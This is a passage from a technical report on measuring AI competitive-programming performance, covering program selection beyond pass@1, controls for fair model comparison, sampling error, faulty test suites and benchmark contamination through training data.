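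According to *A short comment on AlphaCode*, AlphaCode's method depends completely on having example inputs and outputs to filter programs with. The comment also suggests that if 20-line programs take a million samples, 200-line programs might take 10^60. That estimate assumes the model stays the same, and better models need far fewer samples. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023), AlphaCode 2, a successor built on Gemini Pro, needed about 100 samples to match what AlphaCode achieved with a million. With a million samples, it solved 43% of 77 recent Codeforces problems within ten attempts, compared with AlphaCode's 25%. Like AlphaCode, it kept the ten largest groups of programs, but it used a separate scoring model to pick the program to submit from each.

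### Where a selected score falls between pass@1 and pass@k

Suppose each program a model writes has a 0.1 probability of solving a problem, and the model draws 20 programs independently. Pass@1 is 0.1 and pass@20 is 1 − 0.9^20 = 0.88. If only one program can be submitted, picking at random scores 0.1 on average, however many programs are drawn, while a method that always picks a correct program when there is one scores 0.88.

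Real choosers are usually somewhere in between. Suppose that every correct program passes some check, that a wrong program passes it with probability f, and that the system submits a random survivor. Let p be the model's success rate and k the number of samples. A sample survives with probability s = p + (1 − p)f, and a survivor is correct with probability p/s. The selected score is therefore

(p/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^k],

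which is the chance that a survivor is correct times the chance that there is at least one survivor.

| Chance that a wrong program passes the check (f) | Selected score, 20 samples | Selected score, 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no check) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 0 (perfect check) | 0.88 | 1.00 |

If a check lets through one wrong program in ten (f = 0.1), the score levels off at 0.53, because extra samples add wrong survivors about as fast as right ones. Pass@k keeps rising towards 1, so the gap between it and the score widens as k grows. Allowing more submissions narrows the gap. With 20 samples, about four programs survive the check, so a system with ten submissions could nearly always try them all and score 0.88.

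### The parts of o1-ioi

OpenAI built o1-ioi for the 2024 IOI by training o1 further with reinforcement learning on hard programming problems and adding a selection procedure. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports o1-ioi's rating after each step.

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, no selection | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, public-test filter | 2092 |
| o1-ioi, full strategy | 2214 |
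| o3 | 2724 |

The full strategy scores 541 points above o1. The extra training accounts for 134 of these, the public-test filter for 285 and the rest of the procedure for 122, so the filter, which is the simplest step, gave more than half of the gain. Even the score of 1807 comes from up to ten submissions per problem.

The rest of the procedure resembled AlphaCode's, but the model handled more of the steps. For the IOI, the system sampled 10,000 programs per subtask. The model also wrote random input generators and validators, which are programs that check whether an input obeys the subtask's limits. The team kept an input if at least 75% of the validators accepted it, and collected 256 inputs per subtask. The system grouped programs that gave identical outputs on all 256 inputs into clusters. It ranked the clusters using a learned scoring function, their errors on the generated and public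 tests, and how many of their programs it had already submitted.

| IOI 2024 submissions | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| o1-ioi, 50 random programs per problem | 156 |
| o1-ioi, 50 selected programs per problem | 213 |
| o1-ioi, 10,000 submissions per problem | 362.14 |
| o3, 50 programs per problem | 395.64 |

o1-ioi scored 213 points in the contest under the human contestants' limits, which placed it in the 49th percentile. Choosing submissions at random would have scored 156 points, and unlimited submissions would have scored 362, just above the gold threshold of about 360. The samples therefore contained enough correct programs for a gold medal, but selection recovered only 57 of the 206 points separating those two scores.

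o3 scored higher with a much simpler rule. OpenAI drew 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 for which the model had done the most computation. The paper concludes that o3 did not need hand-built selection. That holds for the IOI result, but o3's Codeforces rating of 2724 did use selection, because a learned scoring function ranked the 1,162 samples for each problem. OpenAI gives no rating for o3 without the ranking, but its counts for each problem allow a comparison of solve rates.

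| What o3 may submit | Share of 102 problems solved |
|---|---|
| One random sample (pass@1) | 44.7% |
| The top-ranked of 1,162 samples | 60.8% |
| Ten random samples (pass@10) | 60.6% |
| The ten top-ranked of 1,162 samples | 71.6% |
| All 1,162 samples | 77.5% |

With one submission, the ranking added 16 points, about half of what perfect selection would have added. Nine extra random submissions would have given the same gain. Only six problems had a correct sample among the 1,162 but none in the top ten, while 23 had no correct sample. For o3 on these contests, better selection could have added about six points, and any further gain would have required a better model or more samples.

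### Testing inside a single attempt

Some of this selection now happens before a model submits a program. Because o1 and o3 can run code while they reason, one attempt may already include tests and retries, but pass@1 still counts it as one program.

When o3 checks its fast program against a slow but safe one, it gets the correct outputs for new inputs, which AlphaCode's clustering lacked. This works only for inputs small enough for the slow program, such as the strings of up to four letters in OpenAI's example, and it doesn't test whether the fast program is fast enough.

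o1-ioi could also run code, yet discarding samples that failed the public tests still raised its rating by 285 points. Many of its final programs must therefore have failed tests that it could have run itself. OpenAI does not explain this, but the ability to test evidently did not mean that the model always tested, or that it could repair what it found.

Running code can help without any retraining. In *CP-Agent*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put standard models into a loop that runs code, writes extra tests and retrieves notes from earlier problems. The reported pass@1 on LiveCodeBench Pro rose from 25.8% to 48.5%. That gain is about as large as the smallest gains strong models get from thinking, although some of it may come from the retrieved notes. *Solvita* (2026) reports a similar effect at a higher level. On 76 Codeforces problems, three models rated between 2700 and 2850 on their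 own reached 3000 or more within an agent loop.

With systems like these, "pass@1" also covers very different amounts of work. In *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code*, Silva and Perera (2026) compared direct answers with two multi-step pipelines on 80 LiveCodeBench problems, using OpenAI's gpt-5-mini at its minimal reasoning setting. CodeSIM runs each program on the public tests and repairs the failures. DryRUN, their own pipeline, asks the model to plan, revise the plan, and trace the program on inputs it invents, without running any code.

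| Method | pass@1 | Mean tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, examples removed from the statement | 46.3% | 1,469 |
| CodeSIM | 64.2% | 40,976 |
| DryRUN | 67.5% | 28,567 |

Each pipeline's result counts as one attempt, although the two use 19 and 28 times as many tokens as a direct answer. On the 37 hard problems, asking the model to plan before writing code raised the score from 27.9% to 43.2%, and the later steps together raised it to 53.2%. Much of the gain therefore came from having the model reason first, which a reasoning model does without the pipeline.

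Public tests are often so simple that a wrong program passes them easily. CodeSIM accepts a program once it passes these tests, and on hard problems it produced more programs that passed the public tests but failed the hidden ones than the other methods did. Silva and Perera call this the overconfidence gap, and it corresponds to a large f in the worked example.

### Better ways of choosing one program

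If public tests are too weak to choose between programs, one option is to have the model itself judge them. In *OpenDeepThink*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) sampled 20 programs per problem from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and had the same model compare random pairs without running any code. They ranked the programs from these verdicts with the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same form as the Elo formula, so a program that beat strong opponents ranks above one that beat weak ones. The system then rewrote the top three-quarters of the programs using the judge's criticisms, also kept the originals of the top quarter, and repeated this for three rounds.

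| Measure | All 192 problems | 64 hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 61% | 11% |
| Best-ranked of the first 20 programs | 72% | 23% |
| Best-ranked after three rounds of rewriting | 83% | 50% |
| pass@20 of the first 20 programs | 83% | 50% |

The hard problems resemble the worked example, with a success rate near 0.1 and 20 samples, but their pass@20 is 50% instead of about 90% because successes cluster on some problems. Half of the hard problems had no correct program among the first 20, so no selection method could have solved them from that pool. Selection alone added 12 points. Most of the further gain came from rewriting, which produces new programs, so pass@20 was not a ceiling on the final score, and the match between the two is a coincidence.

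On 500 test pairs from an informatics olympiad training set, the model picked the better program 86% of the time when it compared the two directly and 59% of the time when it scored them separately. A model judging one program alone tends to approve it even when it is wrong. The full procedure takes about 285 model calls per problem.

Another option is to find inputs that better distinguish the candidates. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, trained a model to read two candidate programs, run them, and search for a valid input on which their outputs differ. All the candidates then run on the inputs it finds. On each input, each program in the largest group with matching outputs gets a vote, and the program with the most votes is chosen. The table shows the results for Qwen3-235B-Thinking with 64 samples and one submission per problem.

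| Benchmark | pass@1 | Chosen by a scoring model | Chosen by votes on random inputs | Chosen by votes on the verifier's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 75.4% | 73.6% | 82.2% | 84.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 74.7% | 74.9% | 78.9% | 82.9% |
| Codeforces | 39.7% | 34.4% | 45.4% | 50.9% |
| OJBench | 37.1% | 34.9% | 44.2% | 48.6% |
| ICPC-Eval | 23.6% | 22.0% | 29.7% | 31.2% |

The scoring model, which rates each program without running it, did worse than a random pick on four of the five benchmarks. Choosing among samples can therefore give a score below pass@1 when the selection method favors wrong programs. Selecting with the trained verifier raised scores by 7.6 to 11.5 points. Most of that gain came from the first eight samples, and going from eight to 64 added only one to three points.

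Ma and colleagues also found two programs that had both passed a benchmark's hidden tests but gave different answers, 159 and 167, to the same seven-number input, so at least one was wrong. Selecting programs by agreement can therefore lose a benchmark point by rejecting an incorrect program that the hidden tests accept.

### Choosing for the IOI with open models

The IOI allows 50 submissions per problem, which makes choosing programs easier than if only one were allowed, but it is still hard when nearly every program is wrong. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, describe GenCluster, which drew 5,000 programs per subtask from gpt-oss-120b and clustered them by their outputs on 100 generated inputs, much as o1-ioi did. It then ran a tournament in which the program with the longest reasoning trace represented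 each cluster. The model compared each representative with those of ten random clusters, and GenCluster submitted first from the clusters with the most wins.

| How GenCluster's authors chose 50 submissions per problem | IOI 2025 score |
|---|---|
| Programs with the longest reasoning | 277.36 |
| Largest clusters first | 299.87 |
| Random programs | 300.10 |
| Tournament, random program represents each cluster | 406.49 |
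| Tournament, longest reasoning represents each cluster | 446.75 |

The gold threshold was 438.3. Submitting from the largest clusters first, which is AlphaCode's rule, did no better than random choice. Correct programs agree with one another, but on problems this hard there are too few of them to form the largest cluster, and programs that share a mistake can form a larger one. Choosing by reasoning length alone worked for o3 in 2024 but did worse than chance here, although it did help to pick a good program within a cluster.

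The result comes from a single run and took a lot of compute. Samadi and colleagues used about 7.3 billion tokens to write the programs and another 7.3 billion to judge them. More samples also widened the gap between the submitted score and the score with unlimited submissions, as expected from the worked example when the chooser is imperfect.

### Learning from the judge

GenCorrect, the method that Ficek and colleagues used with their Nemotron models, relies more on feedback from the judge than on choosing well. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs per problem. The software keeps those that compile, selects the ten that differ most in their text, and submits them. The judge returns a score for every subtask. The next prompt contains the best subtask scores so far, several earlier programs, and an instruction to pick one unsolved subtask and work on it. Five rounds of ten submissions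 use up the IOI's limit of 50.

| IOI 2025 score | Nemotron-3-Nano-CC | Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC |
|---|---|---|
| One sample per problem | 291 | 304 |
| After round 1 (10 submissions) | 360.6 | 343.9 |
| After round 5 (50 submissions) | 468.2 | 502.0 |
| Best of 200 samples on each subtask, unlimited submissions | 461 | 505 |

Of Nano-CC's rise from 291 to 468 points, about 70 points came from choosing ten submissions from 200 programs, and 108 came from four more rounds with feedback. Poor selection in the first round left Nano-CC about 100 points below its 200-sample score and Ultra-CC about 160 below. With feedback, both models had roughly matched their 200-sample scores by round five, using only 50 submissions.

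Feedback helped less on the 2025 ICPC problems, where the judge reports only whether a program is right. Nano-CC's average rose from 8.6 to 9.4 problems out of 12 and Ultra-CC's from 9.0 to 9.6, and both levelled off after two or three rounds. A rejection gives a model very little information, unlike a subtask score, which shows which part of a problem remains unsolved. The models also had fewer problems left to solve.

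GenCorrect generated at most 6,000 programs for the six IOI problems, while GenCluster generated 195,000 for their 39 subtasks. The two used different models, so the gap can't be attributed to the methods alone, but it suggests that a judge's verdicts can replace a great deal of sampling. The same team combined feedback with a larger final round of sampling and selection in its live IOI 2026 run.

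### What these methods use that a pass@1 test withholds

A basic pass@1 test gives the model the problem statement, including the public tests as text, but no other attempts to compare with and no verdict from the judge.

| Method | Programs per problem | Runs code before submitting | Submissions | Use of the judge's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 without tools | 1 | No | 1 | None |
| pass@1 with tools | 1, plus any drafts | Yes | 1 | None |
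| OpenDeepThink | 20, plus 45 rewrites | No | 1 | None |
| Ma and colleagues' verifier | 8 or 64 | Yes | 1 | None |
| AlphaCode | Up to 1,000,000 | Yes | 10 | Stops after a success |
| o1-ioi at the IOI | 10,000 per subtask | Yes | 50 | Skips solved subtasks and rules out programs that contradict them |
| GenCluster | 5,000 per subtask | Yes | 50 | Skips solved subtasks |
| GenCorrect | Up to 1,000 | Compiles only | 50 | Guides new programs |

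Of the entries in this table, only the verdicts give information about the hidden tests. The others add computation on the problem statement, which a model could in principle do within one long attempt. Contest rules allow verdicts, so the IOI scores are fair as contest results, but they include feedback that pass@1 excludes by design. OpenDeepThink's 83% and Gemini's 61% were achieved with the same information about each problem, but OpenDeepThink took about 285 model calls and Gemini took one.

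## What must a fair comparison hold equal?

Besides the number of model calls, several less visible settings can make two reported pass@1 scores differ: the output-token limit, the temperature, the number of runs, the prompt, the programming language, access to code execution, the problem window (the range of release dates that the problems come from) and the test suite. Most of these settings affect one model's score more than the other's, so they change the gap between the models.

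### How far each setting moves the gap

Ivanova and colleagues ran the separate Thinking and Instruct versions of Qwen3-235B under several conditions. Each row changes something from the first row.

| Condition | Thinking | Instruct | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, problems from February to May 2025, temperature 0.2 | 74.0% | 43.8% | 30.2 |
| Temperature 1.0 | 73.7% | 44.3% | 29.4 |
| TypeScript | 62.5% | 19.5% | 43.0 |
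| Ruby | 49.4% | 41.5% | 7.9 |
| Problems from July 2024 to May 2025 | 76.7% | 49.5% | 27.2 |
| All 1,055 problems | 85.6% | 59.8% | 25.8 |

The programming language is the most important thing to hold equal. The same two models are 8 points apart in Ruby and 43 in TypeScript, and benchmark designers don't agree on a default language. Quan and colleagues asked for C++ because most of their models did best in it, but the 24 models in Multi-LCB averaged 48% in Python and about 44% in C++. This may be because several of the Multi-LCB models, which are newer, did their reasoning training mostly in Python.

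Older problems raised the Instruct model's score by 16 points and the Thinking model's by 12. The older problems may be easier, or they may have been in the training data, a question discussed in the next section.

Temperature hardly affected this pair's scores, but it affected others a great deal. DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) scored 66.6% in Python at 0.6 and 59.8% at 1.0. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 instead rose from 39.4% at 0.2 to 47.6% at 1.0, so its lead over Qwen3-Coder-30B, which scored 36.6% at both temperatures, grew from 3 points to 11. Giving every model the same temperature can therefore favor some models over others, and using each developer's recommended setting is probably fairer.

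Output limits mostly affect reasoning models. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) tested the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-30B on LiveCodeBench with a limit of 16,384 tokens and found scores of 43.8% and 51.7%, a gap of 8 points. Ivanova and colleagues, who set the limit separately for each model, found 40.6% and 69.4% on problems from July 2024 to May 2025, a gap of 29 points. The problems and temperatures also differed, but only the Thinking score changed much between the two studies, so the limit probably accounts for most of the difference in the gap.

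The number of runs matters more for some models than for others. Over ten Python runs at temperature 0.2, Ivanova and colleagues report a spread of ±0.6 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a standard code model, and ±12.4 for the reasoning model OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron-1.1-32B. A single run of the reasoning model could easily score ten points above or below its average.

Prompts can unintentionally shorten the reasoning trace. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) compares LiveCodeBench problems posed alone with the same problems posed in a multi-turn conversation. In the conversation, Qwen3.5-27B's average trace fell from 22,837 tokens to 6,222, and its score fell from 87% to 81%. gpt-oss-120b's score fell from 89% to 83%. Extra text does not always lower scores. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Gu, De and colleagues put up to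 32,000 tokens of unrelated code before each problem, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's pass@1 stayed between 61% and 63%.

CP-Agent's loop, which includes code execution, nearly doubled the score of standard models, but there is less evidence that such loops help reasoning models. Gu and colleagues gave the model the error messages from failed public tests and asked for a new program, but independent attempts still did better. On one problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept failing the same public test and submitted identical code on its fifth, seventh and eighth attempts.

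These effects add up when two scores come from different laboratories. Ivanova and colleagues re-ran 17 published Python results, and 16 came out lower than published, by as much as 8.6 points for Qwen3-8B. Their low temperature of 0.2 may explain part of that shortfall, since Qwen3-8B gained four points on newer problems when they raised it to 0.6. Comparing one model's developer-reported score with an in-house score for the other can therefore create a gap of several points.

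### One long answer or several short ones

Even with every setting matched, a reasoning model usually uses far more tokens per problem. DeepSeek-R1 generated about 16 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 on LiveCodeBench Pro, so a user could get about 16 V3 answers for the same number of tokens as one R1 answer. Whether the 16 answers are more useful depends on how well the user can pick out a correct one.

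Under the pass@k formula, 16 independent direct answers match a reasoning model that solves a problem half the time if each answer has a 4.2% chance of being right. This assumes a perfect checker, which always picks a correct answer when there is one. With an imperfect checker, each answer needs a much higher chance of being right, under the formula from the previous section.

| Chance that a wrong program passes the check | Direct success rate needed to match |
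|---|---|
| 0 (perfect check) | 4.2% |
| 0.1 | about 10% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 (no check) | 50% |

An equal-cost experiment that scores the short answers by pass@k assumes the top row. Contest systems usually have something closer to the middle rows.

Ma, He and colleagues (2025) started this line of work in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, using the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1. They turned thinking off with a one-sentence reasoning trace, and equalised token use by forcing the model to give its final answer at a set limit. On mathematics sets, the model did better without thinking when the limit was small. With about 700 tokens on AMC 2023, it solved 51.3% of problems without thinking and 28.9% with thinking.

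LiveCodeBench was the exception, as thinking gave the higher pass@1 even at small token limits, probably because turning it off did not shorten the answers much. As k grew, the mode without thinking caught up, and at the largest k it led at every token limit. But both modes were given the same number of equally short answers, up to 16, so this result does not show how one long answer compares with 16 short ones.

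The pass@k results also assume a perfect way to choose among the samples, which Ma, He and colleagues had only for formal proofs, where a proof checker can verify each one. For mathematics, they could choose by voting. Programs that do the same thing rarely have identical text, so for code they submitted the program the model generated with the most confidence, without running the public tests. This worked poorly, and they name the selection method as a likely reason. The same method also did badly in mathematics, scoring 20.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 33.3% for voting and 53.7% for pass@k.

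Galanti and colleagues compared models on code using closer to equal compute. From the programs that passed the public tests, they submitted the one to which the model had given the highest average token probability. These are the results for the two versions of Qwen3-30B on 175 LiveCodeBench problems, with the time for a batch of 40 problems and the energy for each.

| Model | Tries | Score | Time | Energy per problem |
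|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 1 | 43.8% | 115 s | 1,707 J |
| Instruct | 8 | 53.0% | 199 s | 4,317 J |
| Thinking | 1 | 51.7% | 186 s | 3,899 J |
| Instruct | 50 | 52.6% | 468 s | 11,156 J |
| Thinking | 8 | 62.2% | 578 s | 13,670 J |

Eight direct answers scored 1.3 points more than one thinking answer at similar cost, but that difference is about two problems out of 175 and could easily be noise. On short Python functions, eight direct answers took less than half the time of one thinking answer and nearly matched its score on MBPP with extra tests, but the thinking answer was both better and faster on HumanEval with extra tests.

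The tie on LiveCodeBench probably overstates how well the short answers do, because the 16,384-token limit seems to have lowered the Thinking model's score considerably. Ivanova and colleagues' figures for the larger pair support this. In Python, Qwen3-235B-Instruct solved 43.8% of the newest problems with one try, 53.0% with five and 55.7% with ten, counting a problem as solved if any try was correct. The Thinking version solved 74.0% with one try. Ten direct answers may be shorter in total than one long trace, so the comparison doesn't hold output length exactly equal, but the Instruct model was gaining little by the tenth try.

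The table above also shows that direct answers stop benefiting from extra tries sooner. The Instruct model's score did not rise between eight tries and 50. After 50 tries, it had written a correct program for about 65% of the problems, 12.5 points more than it could identify with the public tests. The Thinking model's score at 50 tries was 64.6%, 3.4 points below the share of problems it had solved at least once. The two models are three points apart on pass@50 but 12 points apart on the programs they would have submitted.

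For agents that work over many steps, splitting a token budget across several runs beats one long run only when the budget is large. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute compared using a fixed token budget for one run with splitting it between up to ten. At the full budget, ten short runs raised the average success rate of six models from 67.3% to 70.1% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, and from 65.7% to 72.0% on TerminalBench, whose tasks involve a command line. Splitting helped only near the top of the budget range, at 23 to 30 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro and 5 to 10 million on TerminalBench. With smaller budgets, the short runs ended too early. The newest models gained least, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 did worse on TerminalBench with ten runs than with one.

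These figures count a task as solved if any of the ten runs solves it, and a run as a success if any of its submissions was right. They therefore assume perfect selection of both the run and the submission. In the no-feedback condition, the model would not have known which submission was right. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission, scores fell on most of the benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro.

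Another way to spend extra tokens is to show the model its last answer and ask for a better one. Gu and colleagues compared chains of such revisions with the same number of independent attempts. For independent attempts on LiveCodeBench, they submitted the program that passed the most tests, counting both the public tests and tests written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Independent attempts scored higher for every model they tested. The gap narrowed when they chose the best program from each chain in the same way, but it widened again when they used the hidden tests to choose, so poor selection was not the cause. The models thought less when they could see an earlier answer, and they wrote more similar programs. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports a similar result in mathematics. With the total held at 16,000 tokens, several parallel traces gave about 22% higher accuracy than one trace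 that the software kept extending.

Two further results show the limits of this approach. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave a Gemma 3 model a long series of small steps and took a vote among its direct answers, using as many tokens in total as one thinking answer. Voting did much worse than thinking. A mistake in a long calculation carries forward, and voting between short answers can't work through the missing steps. *Think in Parallel, Answer as One* (2025) avoids the need to choose among answers. The model writes several traces, then a single program, averaging its next-token predictions over the traces. Two traces raised DeepCoder-14B's LiveCodeBench score from 55.3% to 61.1%, but four or eight often did worse than two. The method uses about twice the baseline's thinking tokens, so the comparison doesn't hold tokens equal.

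### What counts as equal cost

Ma, He and colleagues measure latency by the length of the longest answer, so sixteen answers generated in parallel count the same as one. Their claim of up to nine times lower latency therefore applies to waiting time, but a customer billed by the token would pay for all sixteen.

On a private machine, the extra answers really can be cheap. To write one token, a chip must read all the model's weights from memory, and one reading can serve many answers at once. Galanti and colleagues approximate the time for one step as

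time = (weight bytes / memory speed) × max(1, B / B*),

where B is the number of answers in progress and B* is the number at which calculation, rather than reading, becomes the bottleneck. For NVIDIA's H100 chip, B* is about 295 by its published specifications. Real costs rise sooner than this: eight direct answers in the table took 1.7 times as long as one and used 2.5 times the energy. The discount also disappears on a busy server, where other users' requests already fill the batch. A comparison on equal tokens, equal time or equal energy can thus give three different winners, and a tester should state which one it holds equal.

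### Sampling error

Gu and colleagues' LiveCodeBench set has 167 problems: 41 easy, 52 medium and 74 hard. If a model writes one program per problem and solves half of them, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 167) = 3.9 points, and the 95% interval is ±7.6 points (1.96 standard errors).

Running the model more often shrinks only part of this. Let N be the number of problems, n the number of runs, and p_i the model's true success rate on problem i. The variance of the score is

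(1/N) × [variance of p_i between problems + average of p_i(1 − p_i) / n].

Running a model more times reduces the variance from chance in each draw, but not the variance from the choice of problems, because another 167 problems would have been a little easier or harder for that model. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 62.2% on this set, with a spread of ±2.0 points over eight attempts. If that is the standard deviation between runs, chance in each draw accounts for less than 30% of the total variance in a single run's score, and the choice of problems accounts for the rest. Averaging eight runs then narrows the 95% interval from ±7.4 points to ±6.4, and an unlimited number of runs would narrow it only to ±6.2.

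The smaller standard errors in the first section, at most 1.4 points with eight samples, cover only the uncertainty in how well a model does on these exact problems. Claims about contest problems in general require the wider interval.

Two models can be compared much more precisely when they are tested on the same problems than on different ones, because a hard problem is hard for both. For example, models A and B could each write one program for each of the same 167 problems.

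| | B solves it | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A solves it** | 70 | 25 |
| **A fails** | 12 | 60 |

A solves 95 problems (56.9%) and B solves 82 (49.1%), a difference of 7.8 points. Treating the two scores as unrelated means adding their variances:

√[(0.569 × 0.431 + 0.491 × 0.509) / 167] = 5.4 points,

which gives an interval of ±10.7. It runs from −2.9 to 18.5 and includes zero. A paired calculation uses the difference on each problem, which is +1 on 25 problems, −1 on 12 and 0 on the other 130. The variance of these values is 37/167 − (13/167)² = 0.2155, so the standard error is √(0.2155 / 167) = 3.6 points and the interval is ±7.0. It runs from 0.7 to 14.8, so A is ahead, though only just.

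McNemar's test leads to the same conclusion using the 37 problems on which the models disagree. If neither model were better, each of those problems would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 12 would occur about 4.7% of the time. The 130 problems on which the models agree don't show which is better.

When each model has several runs, the simplest paired method is the bootstrap. Galanti and colleagues draw a new set of problems at random, with replacement, from the original set, recompute the difference between the two models on it, and repeat 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval. In one comparison, a 7-billion-parameter model with 50 tries beat a 32-billion-parameter model with a single try by 6.3 points on LiveCodeBench, with an interval from 1.8 to 11.1. On MBPP the smaller model led by 0.7 points, with an interval from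 −2.8 to 4.2, which is no evidence of a difference.

Measuring a small gap precisely takes many problems. If A and B still disagreed on 22% of problems, testing them on all 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems would narrow the paired interval to ±2.8 points, and narrowing it to ±2 would take about 2,000 problems. But the larger sets include older problems, whose answers may have leaked into the models' training data.

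### When the tests are wrong

A test suite can accept wrong or slow programs, and it can reject right ones. If it accepts a share a of the correct programs and a share b of the incorrect ones, a model with a true pass@1 of p gets a measured score of

a × p + b × (1 − p).

Suppose the tests pass a share a of correct programs and a share b of incorrect ones. When a and b are the same for both models, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (a − b). With a = 1 and b = 0.1, true scores of 40% and 20% become 46% and 28%, and a 20-point gap becomes 18. Weak tests therefore tend to raise both scores and shrink the gap. But these shares can differ between models. If the tests fail to check speed, a model that often writes programs that give the right output but run too slowly gains more. In LiveOIBench, the stronger reasoning models ran out of time less often, so weak speed tests would probably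 favour the other models.

Quan and colleagues make three criticisms of LiveCodeBench and similar benchmarks. Contest sites usually keep their hidden tests private, so the benchmarks write their own, which are often small and let wrong programs through. The benchmarks also run programs on their own machines, where a time limit may be looser or tighter than on the contest site. Finally, they lack special judges, the programs a contest uses to check answers when a problem has more than one correct answer. Quan and colleagues estimate that about 30% of contest problems need one. For example, if a problem asks for any shortest route, a program may print a valid route that differs from the stored one, and a plain comparison of outputs would mark it wrong.

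The last point affects LiveCodeBench less than it might seem to, because the benchmark excludes problems with several right answers, though this narrows its coverage. Time limits do differ, since Multi-LCB allows each program six seconds per test in every language, while Codeforces allowed two seconds for the "Backspace" problem.

CodeElo avoids all three faults by submitting programs to Codeforces itself. Wang and colleagues object that Codeforces forbids automated access to its judge and limits how often anyone can submit. For their benchmark, AetherCode, they built their own tests and checked them against more than 30,000 human solutions, with at least five correct and 20 incorrect ones per problem. The tests passed every correct solution and failed every incorrect one.

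That zero is partly a result of how the tests were written. Sixty-seven experienced competitors wrote extra tests to fail the same solutions that the team then used to measure the suite, so programs with new kinds of mistake could still pass. Even if the tests had been written without seeing the solutions, rejecting 20 out of 20 wrong programs on a problem would show only that the suite accepts at most 14% of wrong programs in general, at 95% confidence. For this reason, the team had another group of contest medallists review the tests. The team also points to the opposite fault in CodeContests, where many generated tests break the limits in the problem statement, so correct programs fail.

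### A protocol

Four scores from one family of models are enough to separate training, thinking and selection.

| Model | Thinking | What the tester scores | The step up from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | Average of all samples (pass@1) | n/a |
| Trained model | Off | Average of all samples (pass@1) | Training, in direct answers |
| Trained model | On | Average of all samples (pass@1) | Thinking |
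| Trained model | On | One program, chosen with the public tests | Selection |

Most published comparisons skip the second row, the reasoning model with thinking off, and so attribute all the effects of training to thinking. On LiveCodeBench, Ma, He and colleagues found that their distilled model, even with its thinking off, clearly beat the ordinary Qwen-32B-Instruct. Its visible answers were still long, so testers should report answer length in every row. They could tell whether training added ability or only reliability by comparing pass@k at large k across the first three rows.

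A comparison at equal token use needs one more run. The tester samples direct answers from the trained model until their total length matches the tokens used by one answer with thinking, then uses the public tests to choose one to submit. If its score matches the one in the third row, thinking has no advantage at that token budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a range of budgets, since a single limit can favour either side.

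The other settings should stay the same in every row:

- The problems date from after the training cutoff of every model in the comparison, and come with official tests or checked ones, including special judges.
- Each model writes in at least two languages, and all models have the same access to code execution.
- The output limit is high enough that few answers reach it, and the tester reports how many do.
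- Each model uses its developer's recommended temperature and writes at least eight programs per problem.
- The tester gives the difference between rows with a paired interval, resampling whole problems.

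## How do test problems leak into training, and how much do scores rise?

Test problems reach training data through web pages, copies of the benchmarks, and the problem sets and reasoning traces that developers use to train reasoning models. This leakage can account for none of a model's score or nearly all of it. The gain is larger if the model is large, if the problem appeared many times in training, and if it appeared late in training. The most direct evidence comes from HumanEval, where one recent starting model reproduced 96.3% of the problems and their reference solutions. Evidence for contest problems is more limited because the main controlled experiments used mathematics and question answering.

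### The routes in

When a contest ends, participants post their solutions, and organisers often publish explanations and tests. Any later web crawl can collect them. Many contestants also keep their solutions on GitHub without the problem statement, so a search of the training data for the statement would miss them.

Benchmark files are another source of leaks. HumanEval and CodeContests are free to download, and people copy them into other repositories and data sets. Some evaluations use problems that were published as training data. In *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*, Jha and Jha (2026) tested two models on 315 Codeforces problems from the CodeContests training set, which is older than both models. They acknowledge that their scores reflect both recall and reasoning.

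Reinforcement learning needs problems with tests, and contest archives are an obvious source. The 12,000 problems behind CodeR1-Zero came from LeetCode and from TACO, a public collection of programming problems. For their Nemotron models, Ficek and colleagues gathered 22,000 problems from online platforms and two decades of contests in 16 competition families. Their software collected each problem's statement, limits, reference solutions and any official tests. LiveCodeBench and LiveCodeBench Pro draw on the same kind of archive. If a benchmark problem remains in the training set, training may reward the model for passing the same tests that later determine its score.

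Distillation can pass a leak from one model to another. A teacher model trained on a contest problem can write a derivation of the known solution, and a student model trained on that derivation learns the answer from text that matches no public page.

The route affects the gap between reasoning and standard models. Suppose a model always solves the share m of a benchmark that it has memorised, and solves the rest at its true rate p. Its score is then

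m + (1 − m) × p.

Suppose a reasoning model has a true pass@1 of 60% and a standard model has 30%. Suppose also that 20% of the test problems have leaked, and that a model always solves the leaked problems it trained on. If both models saw the leaked problems in the same pre-training data, they score 68% and 44%, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 24. If only the reasoning model saw them, during its extra training, the scores are 68% and 30%, and the gap grows to 38 points.

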